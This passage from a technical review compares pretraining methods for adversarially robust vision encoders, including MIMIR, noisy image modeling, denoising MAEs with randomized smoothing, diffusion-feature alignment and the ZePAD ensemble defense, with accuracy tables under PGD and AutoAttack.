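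One result supports the frequency account. Prompts limited to the lower frequencies left accuracy at 2.6% under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack. But the default mask blocks a low-frequency region that covers only about 5% of the spectrum. If the low-frequency test used the same boundary, those prompts had far fewer values to adjust. The prompts also helped models that depend less on fine detail, raising accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.1% to 11.9% for the supervised model and from 0.0% to 5.7% for BEiT.

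### Reconstructing clean pictures from perturbed ones

A more direct way to remove non-robust reconstruction cues is to make them unreliable during pretraining. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, perturbed the visible patches to increase an MAE's reconstruction error, then trained the model to reconstruct the clean picture. A cue that the attack can reverse should then be of little use. They also added a penalty to the loss:

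L = ‖ g(z) − x ‖² + λ · I(x + δ, z),  z = f(x + δ)

I(x + δ, z) is the mutual information between the perturbed image x + δ and its representation z, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is hard to compute for images, so a simpler measure of statistical dependence was used instead.

Their argument for the penalty uses a separate classifier. Let p be the probability that this classifier gives different labels to the perturbed picture and the reconstruction. If a perturbation has fooled the classifier, a good reconstruction should restore the correct label, so the two labels should differ. With ten equally likely labels, a standard inequality gives

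I(x + δ, z) ≥ log₂10 − H(p) − p · log₂9

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. If the two labels always agree, the mutual information must be at least 3.3 bits. If they differ half the time, the minimum is 0.7 bits. A low value therefore forces the labels to differ often. But an encoder that gave every picture the same representation would also achieve this, so the reconstruction loss has to keep the useful content.

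A second argument explains why the penalty should remove the perturbation rather than the picture. If x and δ are independent, then

I(x, z) + I(δ, z) ≤ I(x + δ, z)

Xu and colleagues write this as an equality, but the inequality is enough. Reconstruction keeps the first term high, so limiting the total also limits the second. This argument assumes that δ is independent of x, but the attack computes δ from the image. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption suits universal perturbations better.

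The perturbations may even leak hidden content, which was one possible reading of the earlier results from Xiang, Liu and colleagues. An MAE that learned to exploit such a leak would keep information about δ, and the penalty would then help discourage this.

MIMIR's encoder still needs adversarial training during fine-tuning. The table shows results under PGD attacks at 8/255 for a very small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, after the same adversarial fine-tuning.

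| Pretraining | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAE | 69.02% | 42.31% |
| Perturbed inputs, clean targets | 74.69% | 46.28% |
| The same with the penalty (MIMIR) | 76.30% | 47.60% |

Perturbed inputs account for most of the gain, and the penalty adds 1.3 points. On ImageNet, a larger model reached 35.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 when it started from an ordinary MAE and 37.22% when it started from MIMIR. Xu and colleagues report much larger gains over adversarial training from scratch, including a rise from 26.17% to 53.18% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But vision transformers are hard to train from scratch on small datasets, so much of that gain could come from pretraining of any kind.

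After fine-tuning on ordinary images, almost no robustness remained. With only five epochs on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 0.55% for MIMIR and 0.01% for MAE. Huang, Dong and colleagues got a similar result when they pretrained an MAE on perturbed patches and then fine-tuned it normally. Its accuracy at a perturbation size of 1/255 was 8.4% under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack. Pretraining may never have removed the non-robust features, or fine-tuning may have introduced new ones. Attacking the frozen encoders through a linear probe would help distinguish these explanations.

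### Adding noise to the pretraining task

Denoisers seem harder to attack than MAEs, but they also differ in architecture and often receive fresh noise at test time. *Beyond Pretrained Features* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of the training task by changing only how an MAE's input is corrupted. Its method, noisy image modeling, adds Gaussian noise to the whole image instead of hiding patches. The noise level varies from image to image, with an average standard deviation of 75 brightness levels.

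Noise in pretraining made almost no difference under strong attacks. After the usual fine-tuning on ImageNet, the encoder pretrained with noise had 0.31% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255, compared with 0.25% for an ordinary MAE. Both models had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same strength.

Robustness appeared only when the input was also changed at test time. Noise was added to each image, the pretrained encoder and decoder removed it, and the result went to a classifier fine-tuned on denoised images.

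| Model and noise at test time | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, none | 83.05% | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| Noise-pretrained, none | 82.58% | 0.31% | 0.00% |
| Noise-pretrained, 70 levels | 78.68% | 34.61% | 23.24% |
| Noise-pretrained, 140 levels | 70.69% | 39.82% | 33.70% |

As with diffusion models, whether noise hides a perturbation depends on the length of the whole perturbation. You, Liu and colleagues instead reason that the noise overwhelms the perturbation because 140 levels is 35 times the budget of 4. But a perturbation that uses the full budget everywhere is about 11 times as long as the noise is wide in any one direction, so an ideal detector would find it easily. The denoiser must therefore be insensitive to much of the perturbation, or the attack was too weak to find a more effective one. The attack was AutoAttack's version for randomized models, which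 can overstate accuracy.

In a further test at 2/255, where the attacker knew the exact noise, the defended model's best accuracy was much lower but still above the undefended model's. Part of the gain therefore comes from randomness and part from learned denoising.

Noise can also supplement masking. In *Denoising Masked Autoencoders Help Robust Classification* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2022), the model receives a quarter of a noisy picture's patches and has to reconstruct the whole clean picture. The paper evaluates it with randomized smoothing, the defense mentioned earlier, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of a picture. Certified accuracy, which can be measured without running an attack, is the share of pictures for which the vote is right and no perturbation with an l2 length below a given radius can change it.

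The fairest comparison with an ordinary MAE uses linear probes on frozen encoders. With noise of 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale, the MAE classified 32.5% of ImageNet images correctly and was certified on 13.3% at a radius of 0.5. The denoising version classified 58.7% correctly and was certified on 45.3%. It also outperformed the ordinary MAE at two and four times the noise level used in pretraining.

This is good evidence that pretraining on noise changes the encoder itself. But the guarantee depends entirely on how consistent the model's predictions are under random noise, which is what it was trained for. The guarantee also covers only the vote, so a single pass on a clean picture could still be fragile. The radius is small too, since a perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 picture, changes each value by a third of a brightness level.

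Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned their encoders on noisy images. At radius 0.5, the base-size model reached 69.6% certified accuracy and the large model reached 73.6%. An earlier system that passed images through a diffusion model and then a BEiT classifier reached 71.1%. They don't report results for an ordinary MAE fine-tuned the same way, so these results don't show how much the noise in pretraining contributed.

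### Using denoiser features as a guide

A classifier can learn from a denoiser without running it at test time. Huang, Chen and Lin added a term to adversarial training that aligns the classifier's features with those of a frozen diffusion model:

L = L_AT − λ · cos( P(h(x + δ)), d(x_t) )

L_AT is the standard adversarial training loss, h gives the classifier's features, d gives the denoiser's features for a lightly noised copy of the clean image, and P is a small trainable network that translates between the two feature spaces. After training, the classifier uses neither the diffusion model nor random noise, so randomness at test time can't explain its robustness.

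The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Some runs also used synthetic training images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset, model and synthetic pictures | Adversarial training | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10, none | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B, none | 49.40% | 51.77% |
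| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B, 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, 4 million | 54.88% | 55.53% |

The gains are consistent but small. The gain on CIFAR-10 is smaller with synthetic images. The same diffusion model generated those images, so the classifier may already have learned from them some of what the features would add.

Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.62% to 89.18% in the first row. The gain seems to depend on learning to denoise, and not just on having a good teacher, because using the classifier trained on noisy pictures, described earlier, as the teacher gave worse results than using no teacher.

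Huang, Chen and Lin also tried MAE, DINOv3 and CLIP as teachers on ImageNet. Training collapsed within a few epochs every time, even when they reduced λ from 1.2 to 0.1. They suggest that these encoders' features don't stay stable under perturbation because their training involved no denoising. But a technical mismatch could also cause the collapse. Even the ImageNet diffusion model had two feature channels with abnormally large values, which made its features a less effective guide, so the researchers corrected for them. The failed runs also don't measure how robust MAE's features are.

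Varying the noise in the teacher's input images tenfold hardly changed the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which stayed between 63.91% and 64.30%. Noisier images might have produced a more robust student if heavier noise removed more non-robust features. Adversarially fine-tuning the diffusion encoder itself gave 55.76%, barely better than the ordinary WRN-34-10 in the table.

Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the aligned classifiers' representations more accurately, which suggests less superposition, with features packed less tightly. Without synthetic data, the number of directions needed to keep 99% of clean accuracy rose from 14 to 42. Spreading features over more directions should reduce interference, but the experiment doesn't show that this is why accuracy under attack improved.

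### How the gains compare with adversarial training

Adversarial training is a point of comparison for all these methods. The results below are for ImageNet under AutoAttack. The models differ between rows, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Change | Budget | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency prompts, differentiable choice | 1/255 | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Noise instead of masks in pretraining | 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
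| The same, with denoising at test time | 4/255 | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Adversarial training of an MAE | 4/255 | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| MIMIR instead of MAE, then adversarial training | 4/255 | 35.6% | 37.2% |
| Alignment during adversarial training | 4/255 | 49.4% | 51.8% |

Denoising at test time is the only change that rivals adversarial training, and that result holds only if the attack used to test it was strong enough to handle the defense's random noise. Changes to pretraining improve robustness by a percentage point or two when adversarial training follows, and by almost nothing otherwise. The noise-pretrained encoder from You, Liu and colleagues reached 34.84% after adversarial training, barely above the 34.56% for an MAE.

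The adversarial training setup matters more than the pretraining before it. In Xu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, using stronger training attacks and training for 300 epochs instead of 100 raised MIMIR's accuracy from 37.22% to 46.10%. That gain was several times the gain from replacing MAE with MIMIR.

### Defending an encoder that is already public

Many users download an encoder and can't repeat its pretraining. Adversarial fine-tuning can protect these users, but it can also lower accuracy on clean inputs. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, cite an earlier defense, Gen-AF, that raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%.

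ZePAD combines three encoders. Two are public encoders, pretrained by different methods and then adversarially fine-tuned. The third is trained only on the user's clean images. Each encoder has its own classification head, and more confident heads get more weight in the final prediction.

They tested it on encoders from 11 self-supervised methods, none of them an MAE or a diffusion model. They attacked the encoders with AdvEncoder, the universal attack described earlier, with a perturbation limit of 10/255. When they used CIFAR-10 throughout, average accuracy under attack rose from 22.41% to 78.27%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 93%.

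In an experiment with animal photographs, a DINO encoder alone had 35.46% accuracy under attack. Combining three encoders, without adversarial fine-tuning, raised this to 59.40%, and the full system reached 74.71%. So about three fifths of the improvement came from adding encoders that the attacker had not targeted.

This suggests that much of what a universal perturbation exploits is specific to one encoder, as we would expect from adversarial bugs or from amplification that differs between training runs. But the three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning still lost 31 points from their clean accuracy of 90.84%. This loss could come from patterns that all three use or from the attacked encoder outvoting the other two. Scoring each encoder separately on the same perturbed pictures would distinguish between these explanations.

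### Dropping a feature or turning it down

An encoder can become more robust by discarding a fragile pattern or by responding to it less strongly. In the two-axis example, the encoder multiplied the first coordinate by 5. Reducing the factor to 1 removes the amplification without losing information, because the decoder can adjust. Reducing it to 0 discards the coordinate, along with anything it predicted. Both changes weaken a feature-distance attack, but only the second makes clean reconstructions worse.

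Adversarial training and MIMIR's penalty can each reduce an encoder's reliance on non-robust features or its amplification of small perturbations, so their robustness gains don't show which of the two caused the vulnerability. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, a small transformer pretrained with MIMIR had 78.69% clean accuracy, compared with 77.45% for MAE. This hints that MIMIR didn't discard many useful features, since losing them might have lowered accuracy. But fine-tuning could have restored them, and features that help reconstruction need not help classification.

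Training on random noise has a more selective effect, mainly discouraging reliance on patterns that are already faint in the input. If noise is added before the encoder, an encoder that magnifies a faint pattern fivefold also magnifies the noise in that pattern fivefold, so changing the amplification doesn't make the pattern any easier to read. The frozen denoising MAE's advantage under noise is therefore better evidence of which patterns it uses than of how strongly it responds to them. Measurements of its latent amplification on clean inputs and its accuracy under a direct attack without added noise are missing.
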